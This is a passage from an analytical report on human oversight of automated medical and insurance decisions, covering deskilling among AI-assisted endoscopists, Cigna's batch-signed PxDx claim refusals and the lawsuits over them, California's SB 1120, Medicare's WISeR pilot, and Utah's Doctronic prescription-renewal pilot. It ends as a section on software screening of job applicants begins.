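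The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, and the detection rate also fell by about a fifth. The fall in the average was not statistically significant, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises objections from critics who find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weak, because a few patients with many adenomas make the average a noisier measure than the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas, those most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. That is mildly reassuring, but there were so few that the true rate could have changed by almost half in either direction.

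The fall was also much larger among the five women, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, whose rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women therefore account for about two-thirds of the total decline. An unusually high rate in one period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the large falls at the two centres with the highest initial rates. It would explain the overall fall only if the doctors as a group had done unusually well in the three months before the software arrived.

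The decline in detection is fairly well established, but its cause is uncertain. The researchers had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI and did not know how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that does not require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

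| Colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' performance hardly changed, though the confidence interval allows for a fall of about five percentage points after they stopped using AI, nearly as large as the one in the Polish study. They also did no better while using the software, so they may never have relied on it much.

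The less experienced group's apparent success in keeping some of its improvement is mostly due to a change in which doctors performed the colonoscopies. Three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average rates. If every doctor had kept their original rate, this change alone would have produced a group rate of about 36%.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Japanese results do not fit this explanation easily. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre that had AI in half its examination rooms for three years, so doctors there also alternated between working with and without it. In 4,712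 colonoscopies on matched patients, unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced improved even without it, while those with lower rates stayed about the same.

Doctors could plausibly learn from the boxes. A box around a polyp that the doctor has overlooked is immediate feedback, and after enough of them the doctor may recognise similar polyps unaided. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the Japanese study the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. That is too strong. Doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss caused by AI, and there was no group without access to the software. Some of the researchers had also helped to develop it. (The editorial also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but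 every doctor in that study was experienced.)

### Losing a skill, never learning it, and searching less

Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, asks in Rosenbluth's article whether this matters, since the stethoscope also made older skills obsolete. Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist who wrote the commentary on the Polish study, replies that AI differs because people have to keep overseeing it. Even if the software is always on, a doctor needs some unaided ability to find the polyps it misses.

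Deskilling in the strict sense means losing an ability one had. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* attributes it to less independent practice, much as Bainbridge did for plant operators. A deskilled endoscopist may look at a flat, pale polyp and no longer recognise it. The catch rate then falls because the doctor needs that ability to find polyps the AI has not boxed. Some evidence of such losses comes from Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest*, which mentions accountants who had relied on automated software for more than a decade and could no longer do some routine tasks without it.

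Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of doctors with decades of experience were unlikely to change much in three months. They use this to rule out changes unrelated to AI, but it is also an argument against rapid deskilling, especially as the doctors still did 47% of their diagnostic colonoscopies without AI.

A change in attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. Searching less is partly a sensible response to a reliable tool, because if the software marks nearly every polyp, a careful search rarely finds another. The doctor then misses an unmarked polyp that he or she would recognise, because he or she never looks at that part of the screen. In an eye-tracking study that Olabintan and colleagues describe, trainees using AI moved their eyes less and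 concentrated on areas where they expected boxes to appear. If this habit carries over to days without AI, it could produce the Polish result with no loss of skill. According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, Marcin Romańczyk, one of the Polish researchers, said they could not tell whether doctors saw less or examined patients differently.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, offer a more favourable interpretation. They think doctors may shift their attention to work the software cannot do, such as exposing parts of the bowel that the camera would otherwise miss. This could make doctor and software better together. But better exposure should also have helped the Polish doctors on days without AI, when detection fell.

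Trainees may never learn to find polyps by themselves, because they get little practice at searching if the AI's box always appears first. Their catch rate without AI is then low from the start, and a hospital that compares doctors before and after AI will not notice, because it has no earlier rate for these doctors. The less experienced Norwegians had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies, and the Japanese study excluded novices, so neither study shows what happens to someone who trains with AI from the first day.

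The best experimental evidence on learning comes from outside medicine. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic randomly assigned 52 software engineers to complete a coding task with or without an AI assistant, Qazinform reports. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a quiz about what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others. The assistant group had particular trouble finding and diagnosing errors, and finding errors is a reviewer's job. However, one coding task is very different from years of medical training, in which senior doctors correct trainees' work.

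### Practising without AI

In a 2026 survey of US health workers, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, as Lenharo reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). ESGE published its recommendations on training in late 2025. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, say that doctors should have basic competence in endoscopy before using AI, understand automation bias and learn not to rely exclusively on the software. Hospitals should monitor detection rates before, during and after they introduce it, and may consider removing it if performance suffers. (Mori also worked on the Polish and Norwegian studies.)

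The curriculum's six formal statements do not recommend regular practice without AI. The evidence is too limited for the curriculum to recommend when in training to introduce AI. Pedersen and colleagues would give trainees priority for AI because trainees found more polyps with it. But trainees would also be harmed the most if the software kept them from learning to search for polyps.

Some doctors want to go further than ESGE. Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled periods with the software off, in routine work or in simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter about the Polish study, ask for AI-free sessions for trainees, formal tests of competence, and teaching on serrated lesions, a kind of growth that the adenoma detection rate mostly doesn't count.

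There is little evidence that unaided practice helps. Mori and colleagues found no study of training in how to work with AI, in endoscopy or elsewhere. The Polish centres tested unaided work by accident, since the software was off for almost half of their diagnostic colonoscopies. If AI caused the decline, that much unaided work did not prevent it. But the doctors were not treating those procedures as training, and nobody showed them which polyps they had missed, so practice with feedback might work better.

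Monitoring detection rates makes sense for a whole department but is of little use for one doctor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies before the change and 820 after it. The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 each in the earlier period.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors work under different arrangements in a random order. Such a trial could compare constant use of AI with use interrupted by unaided practice, then test the doctors on recorded colonoscopies containing polyps that the software missed. That would measure the catch rate directly, which none of the three studies did. Practising on recordings would also avoid the risk of switching the software off in the clinic, where a doctor might miss a polyp that the software would have revealed.

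## Doctors who sign insurers' refusals

In the United States, health insurers generally pay for a treatment that a doctor orders only if they consider it medically necessary. They may decide this before the treatment, in a step called prior authorisation, or after the doctor has sent the bill. Many states require a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

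Usually a nurse screens the claim, and then a medical director examines the patient's records and the insurer's coverage policy. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated the insurer Cigna. Former insurance executives told ProPublica that refusing a claim this way can cost a few hundred dollars. Many routine tests cost no more than that, so before software made refusals cheap, Cigna often spent less by paying the bill without review.

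### How Cigna's doctors approved refusals

More than a decade ago, Cigna introduced software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". A medical bill carries one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis, and the software checks whether Cigna's policy accepts the diagnosis as a reason for the procedure. If it does, Cigna pays the claim automatically. If not, Cigna sends the claim to a medical director as a proposed refusal.

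Former employees told ProPublica that the directors saw no patient records and signed the refusals in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Every month the directors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

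Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these refusals. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it, but Cigna declined to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although documenting a deficiency requires a test. Seven months after the test, a doctor outside the company read the records and found the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

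Cigna says the reporting was full of errors. By its account, PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and 94% of the claims that go through it are paid automatically. Cigna says patients have already had their treatment, their doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and doctors in its network should not bill patients for a refused claim. It also says it sends a physician no more than 50 claims at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*. Both sides describe batches of up to 50 but disagree about what the doctors do with them. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information.

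Cigna also denies that PxDx uses AI or even an algorithm. PxDx only compares codes with a fixed list, so it is not a learning system, though most programmers would call it an algorithm. The case is still relevant to AI because rubber-stamping depends on how an organisation sets up the reviewer's work, not on how the software reaches its output. If the reports are right, Cigna's doctors, unlike the physicians in the Pakistani trials, had neither the time nor the information to check the output, so even a doctor with no automation bias could not have caught the errors.

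### What review time can prove

The number of refusals limits the time a doctor could have spent on each claim, so the disputed average matters less. Cigna's internal spreadsheet, which former Cigna doctors said counted refusals, listed 121,000 for one medical director in the first two months of 2022. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the spreadsheet. In roughly 340 working hours, and with no other duties, this director could have spent at most about ten seconds per claim. That may be enough to compare two codes with a policy, which is roughly what Cigna describes, but it is not enough to read a patient's history.

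For all 300,000 refusals, the time adds up as follows:

| Average time per refusal | Doctors' hours in total | Full-time doctors needed for two months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.3 |
| 10 seconds | 833 | 2.5 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 15 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 | 74 |

A very short review time is good evidence of rubber-stamping, but a long one does not prove that the doctor examined the case. The doctors had the authority and training to change the result, but if they saw only the codes that the software had already compared, they lacked the information to do so, and more time would have added little.

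Proper review would have removed much of the reason for using PxDx. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. Its staff estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, which is roughly $135 per refusal. If a real review costs more than $135, it is cheaper for the insurer to pay the claim. A law that requires real review therefore protects patients with small bills partly by making refusals unprofitable, whether or not the reviewers find any mistakes. The employers and members who fund the plan pay for these extra claims, some of which will be for tests that nobody needed.

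### The lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. Their plans stated that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument in the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that the plans' wording does not let an algorithm decide merely because "a medical director pushes the button". He also allowed a claim under a California law that lets only licensed professionals refuse care as medically unnecessary, reasoning that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. On a motion to dismiss, a court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how long the doctors spent.

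The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six plaintiffs, including the woman the case is named after, also lost their other claims because they did not answer Cigna's evidence that PxDx had not processed their bills. It's hard for a patient to know whether a refusal came from software.

Cigna also argued that ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, overrides California's rule. The judge held that it does not, because the rule regulates insurance. He reasoned that insurers that must use a licensed professional will probably pay more claims, and that customers can no longer trade this protection for a lower premium.

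By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the patients to request a class action, and the trial is set for 30 November 2027. Another group of patients is suing Cigna over PxDx in Connecticut. A suit filed in November 2023 accuses UnitedHealthcare of using AI to deny claims, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance claims* (2025).

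### California's SB 1120

California passed SB 1120 in September 2024, and it took effect the following January. AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) reproduces the text. The state already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, to make a refusal on medical grounds, and this older rule is the one at issue in the Cigna case. SB 1120 also requires that person to decide "by reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances.

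Software may not deny, delay or modify care for reasons based even partly on medical necessity. The rule covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", including programs too simple to count as AI. A tool that helps with these decisions must use the patient's own clinical information, not only data about a group. It must not discriminate or replace the decisions of health professionals. Regulators can inspect it, and the insurer must periodically review its performance.

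Software may still approve care by itself, since the ban mentions only denying, delaying and modifying care. One sentence requires a professional to make every "determination of medical necessity", but it refers back to the rule on refusals, so it probably does not cover approvals.

The law also covers bills for past treatment, which are what PxDx reviews. The practice that ProPublica reported would almost certainly break the law. The practice as Cigna describes it would be legally doubtful too, because a procedure code, a diagnosis code and a policy contain little information about a patient's individual circumstances. It is less clear whether software may flag a claim for refusal. The flag only sends the claim to a doctor, but this holds up a payment that would otherwise be automatic, and a court might call that a delay.

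SB 1120 sets neither a minimum review time nor a limit on how many cases a doctor may handle. Its only time limits are maximums, normally five business days for a request made before treatment and 72 hours if the patient's health is in serious danger. These limit patients' waits but also push reviewers to work faster. A doctor could easily evade a minimum time by leaving a file open while doing something else. A caseload limit would be harder to evade, because regulators could count the refusals each doctor signs.

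The insurer must give the patient written reasons, including the criteria it used and the clinical grounds, and must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. These requirements make somebody answerable, but they do not prove that anybody examined the case. Software can fill in the reasons, and Cigna says its PxDx letters already gave specific ones. A record of which documents the reviewer opened would be much better evidence, but the law does not require insurers to keep one.

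Regulators can impose fines and must check compliance during their periodic surveys of health plans. A wilful violation by a health plan is a crime, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. Other states may be able to act against the same conduct under older, vaguer rules. Maryland requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible, and its insurance regulator told ProPublica that a director who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply.

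The section of California law that SB 1120 amended does not require insurers to publish how many claims they refuse or how many refusals they reverse on appeal. Older figures suggest appeals correct few mistakes. State senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, cited 49 million refusals nationwide in 2021, of which patients appealed fewer than 0.2%. Cigna expected appeals against about 5% of PxDx refusals. ProPublica reported that a congressional committee's 2023 letter to Cigna about PxDx cited prior-authorisation refusals of which about 80% were overturned.

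If both of those rates applied to the 300,000 refusals, appeals would reverse 12,000, and 285,000 would never be reviewed again. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 80% rate does not show that 80% of all refusals are wrong.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has traditionally required prior authorisation for only a limited set of services (Federal Register, 2025). In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR, which extends prior authorisation to more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six technology companies review the requests, using AI among other tools. If a doctor does not request authorisation in advance, the claim is reviewed before Medicare pays.

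CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires an appropriately licensed clinician to review every refusal, a rule close to California's. But the companies' fee is a share of the spending they avert, so they earn more when Medicare pays for less. Several states forbid such fees when commercial insurers make payment decisions, according to Mondaq.

CMS has tried to offset this incentive. It audits decisions and cuts the fees of companies that make inaccurate ones, and the companies must process unlimited resubmissions at their own expense, according to a question-and-answer sheet from Warren County, New Jersey. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* reports that a company also loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. That penalty will have little effect if Medicare patients appeal as rarely as Becker's figures suggest.

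Within three months, CMS had written to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals that it questioned. The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for them. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes for the group that the records show widespread delays and denials. The group opposes the pilot, but CMS's own letters support part of its argument.

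Neprash and Barnett compared the care patients received in the six pilot states with care in the rest of the country, before and after the pilot began. Steroid injections into the spine fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). They could not tell whether the care patients no longer received was wasteful or necessary. Some of the fall may also come from doctors who stopped proposing these treatments, which would have left no request for a clinician to review.

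The only figure on refusals in Medicare's prior authorization pilot is an official estimate that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved at the first attempt. It is reported in *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the pilot. The company that handles the Texas requests says its technology only automates approvals. If so, its clinicians make every refusal, but the software still determines which requests reach them without an approval. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* doubt that busy clinicians will disagree with the software often enough.

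### Reviewing only the refusals

California and Medicare both require a person to review refusals but let software approve requests on its own. A wrong refusal is usually worse for the patient than a wrong approval, because the patient must go without treatment or pay for it. A wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money, although an unnecessary procedure can also injure the patient. A reviewer who sees only refusals can overturn them but cannot refuse anything the software approved, so even a careless reviewer cannot leave patients with less covered care than the software alone would have.

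Reviewing only refusals also saves a lot of work. If Cigna's 300,000 refusals were the 6% of PxDx claims that it did not pay automatically, reviewing every claim would have meant looking at five million.

Under the Spanish breast-screening strategy, by contrast, nobody read the exams that the software cleared, although a missed cancer harms the woman more than a false alarm does.

Reviewing only refusals does not help much if the reviewer never opens the file. It also leaves the decision with somebody who works for the company that gains from refusing. Independent reviewers have no such interest, but they normally see only the cases that patients appeal. Regulators could instead have outside doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals. With a sample of 400, they could estimate the share that were wrong to within about five percentage points.

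## Prescription renewals in Utah

People who take medicine for a long-term condition need regular prescription renewals, which a doctor or another licensed prescriber normally has to authorise. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. At first a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, but the plan is for most renewals to go there later without a doctor's review. A wrong renewal can keep a patient on a drug that has become dangerous, a risk that a wrong approval by an insurer's software doesn't carry.

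### The waiver

Utah law allows only licensed people to prescribe, so the pilot needed an exemption. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend specific rules for one company to test a new technology. Its contract with Doctronic, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), has signatures from October 2025 despite its title. The contract runs for 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more.

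Utah's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for letting its software authorise renewals. It gave similar protection to doctors who are involved in a renewal only as the named prescriber. A prescription may therefore carry the name of a doctor who never examined the request, without the state disciplining that doctor.

Patients keep their right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In a memo of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals.

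### From request to pharmacy

A patient opens a free account, verifies their identity through an outside company, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose. It checks Surescripts, a national prescription network, for the patient's latest prescription. If it finds a newer one with a different dose, the request goes to a doctor.

Otherwise the software asks the patient what the medicine is for and whether it is working. It asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. The software also screens for drug interactions using a commercial database, according to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

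The software must pass a case to a doctor if the case is complex, contains conflicting information or falls outside the guidelines. Patients can also ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. Each renewal costs the patient $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Surescripts and the interview leave out much of what a medical record contains. The May memo mentions kidney tests, blood-pressure readings, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant, and a hospital letter stopping a drug that still looks current in the pharmacy data. The Office still decided not to require access to the record. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider, and the memo says ordinary renewals often get little attention too, because a covering clinician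 works through a queue of them. The Office recommended that Doctronic ask patients for access to their records or offer them a free remote appointment, and note the reason if they decline.

The Office also argued that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a full record would matter most. That argument is weak because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug that the memo uses as an example of why kidney tests matter. The memo also says that Doctronic should have current laboratory results before it renews certain blood thinners.

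### When the doctor steps back

The agreement reduces review in three phases. Doctors handle the cases that the software passes to them in all three.

| Phase | Patients | Doctor's review of the software's renewals |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

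Published accounts disagree about these numbers. Becker's Hospital Review, citing a Politico report, says doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The agreement says "the first 250 patients" and does not mention classes. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) also counts patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review every decision in that phase. The Office's director can amend the plan in writing, so practice could later differ from the original text.

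Counting by patient rather than by class of medicine gives less protection to people on less common medicines. The agreement sorts its 192 medicines into nine classes, so checking 250 prescriptions in each class would mean 2,250 checks. Only five of the medicines are in the class that prevents blood clots. If patients requested all 192 medicines equally often, six or seven of the first 250 renewals would be for one of those five.

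The agreement lists several things to measure, including how often doctors agree with the software, but it sets no minimum score. The state says Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before phase two begins, and officials will have to judge what counts as consistent safety.

### The first results

In May 2026 Utah published a data sheet on the first five months of the pilot. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report its figures. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, for example because the patient needed new laboratory tests.

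Press accounts give both 91% and 97% as the rate at which doctors agreed with the recommended renewals. The first doctor to look agreed in 91% of cases. In the other 9% that doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. The 97% counts every renewal that either doctor considered appropriate. For 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows:

| Software's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
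|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| | Only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Pass to a doctor (280) | Right to pass it on | 193 |
| | Overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% agreement rate is biased in the software's favor because second doctors reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. Their opinions could raise the rate but not lower it. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, says that doctors agreed with the software as often as with each other. Testing that properly would require second opinions on a random sample of all renewals, including those that the first doctor accepted.

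Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the software's recommendations, and the company has an interest in reaching the phase where doctors no longer check every renewal. They questioned 9% of the recommendations, so they were evidently not approving everything unread. But they judged each renewal on the information that the software had gathered, so we cannot tell from their agreement whether it failed to ask something important. Some of their agreement may also have been deference, because they were reviewing decisions that the software had already made.

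About three months into the pilot, the Office said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its software and its doctors disagreed and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the Office considers harm to typical users unlikely. The state has since started an independent evaluation and plans to have a third party validate Doctronic's data. Both are needed because most of the reassuring evidence so far comes from the company.

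The results also show that review before sending currently stops about 30 of every 1,000 renewals that the software recommends, because they satisfy neither doctor. In phase three all 30 would go to the pharmacy, and a 10% sample would typically include three of them. If Doctronic's risk ratings are right, few of these patients would come to much harm.

Doctronic may also change the software. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, because doctors thought 31% of the cases passed to them did not need to be passed on. The Office says it is in no hurry for this change. If Doctronic loosens the software after phase one, the first 250 patients' renewals, which doctors checked, will have come from a more cautious version, and the agreement does not require the count to restart. Mello warns about vendors changing a tool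 after its approval with less scrutiny than it first received.

### What 250 cases can rule out

Suppose doctors reviewed 250 renewals in phase one and found no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. The upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is therefore about 1.2%, so the result would still be compatible with almost 120 serious errors in every 10,000 renewals.

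| Renewals reviewed, with no serious error | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The top row roughly matches the number of anti-clotting renewals in the earlier example. For those drugs, phase one could end with almost no evidence about safety even if nothing had gone wrong.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they catch only 40%, the upper limit after 250 apparently correct renewals rises from 1.2% to about 3%. The calculation also treats each renewal as independent, but Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, says many patients return for a second or third medicine. Three renewals for one patient provide less information than renewals for three different people, because an omission in one patient's history could affect all three of that patient's renewals.

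The monthly sample in phase three would find rare errors slowly. If the software handled 1,000 renewals a month and one renewal each month contained a serious error, reviewing 10% would give about a 70% chance of finding at least one such error within a year, and reviewing 5% would give about a 45% chance. By the time a reviewer found an error, the patient would probably have been taking the medicine for weeks.

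How much risk is acceptable depends on how risky ordinary renewals are, and according to the May memo, national data on how carefully clinicians check them are limited. Delayed renewals also cause harm. The memo cites an estimate linking about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. If faster renewals prevented some of those deaths, a few more errors could be worth accepting. But the Office said in its three-month update that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for the later phases.

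### Objections from doctors

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. In a letter dated 20 April 2026 and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, because the prescriber has to consider whether the dose is still right, the medicine still works and there are side effects. Patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians raised similar concerns in a letter to the board's chair and opposed letting an AI approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time.

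The next day, the state refused the medical licensing board's request to shut down Doctronic's AI prescribing pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that the pilot already meets the standard of care because a doctor reviews every renewal, and that the board's role is advisory. In a statement to Fierce Healthcare for *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, Doctronic also pointed to the doctors' review in phase one and promised that doctors would stay involved throughout.

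These replies answer the board's objection only for phase one. The concern is more serious in phase three, when the patient's main protection before taking the medicine will be the software's decision to ask for help, with the pharmacist as a further check. The mammograms that no radiologist would read under the Spanish screening strategy raise the same concern. The state invited the board to examine how often doctors agree with the software, and the Office later set up a joint working group with the board.

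The American Medical Association objects to the principle. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that "physicians must remain responsible for clinical decisions". Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned the Office that human review under such plans becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

These critics compare the software with a doctor who reassesses the patient properly. If the usual alternative is a clinician clearing a queue of renewal requests, the software's interview may well be more thorough. Oskowitz told Politico that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but the study that Doctronic submitted to the state, which both co-founders co-wrote, does not support that claim. In 500 urgent-care cases, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2%, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Urgent care is a different task from renewing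 long-term medicines, and agreement with doctors cannot show that the AI is safer than they are.

### Federal authority and the pilot's future

Utah can waive only its own rules, and the agreement leaves Doctronic subject to federal law. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. In January the agency had declined to comment to Politico, saying the matter fell outside its purview.

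Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told Politico that the agency might defer to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or might eventually require the technology to comply with its rules. If the FDA decided that the software was a medical device, Doctronic would struggle to claim the exemption for advice that a health professional can independently review, because most renewals in phase three would take effect without a professional seeing them first.

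About seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare, so doctors were approving every renewal. Early reports had described a system working without them. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's AI pilots on 9 October. The agreement's first 12 months ended later that month. The May memo had recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. By November the state had dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

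Utah has since approved similar plans for other companies. August AI will also renew medicines for long-term conditions. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that its prescribers will first check renewals before they go out, and in later phases only afterwards. August AI needs regulators' written approval before it reduces human oversight. Nolla Health began offering new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels in October. A doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, the next 400 patients' afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. Even if the first 100 prescriptions were all correct, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, though an error with an acne cream is usually less dangerous than one with a heart drug. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its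 pilot, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews.

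## Screening job applicants

Unlike in the Utah pilots, where most decisions are approvals, most decisions in recruitment are rejections, because a vacancy can attract hundreds of applicants and usually only one gets the job. Many large employers sort applications with software that compares each CV with the job advertisement, grades the applicants or ranks them. Workday, an American company that sells such software, says it processed almost a million applications a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Reading one day's applications at one minute each would take about 2,100 people a full working day.

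### Where a person can enter

| What the person does | Files the person sees | Can correct a wrongful rejection | Can correct a wrongful selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the criteria | None | No | No |
| Reads every application | All | Yes | Yes |
| Checks those the AI would reject | Rejected applications | Yes | No |
| Interviews those the AI ranks highest | Top of the ranking | No | Yes |

A bad criterion can do a lot of harm, even though setting the criteria is not human review. An employer who requires five years of unbroken experience rejects applicants who took time off for illness or children without reading their files.

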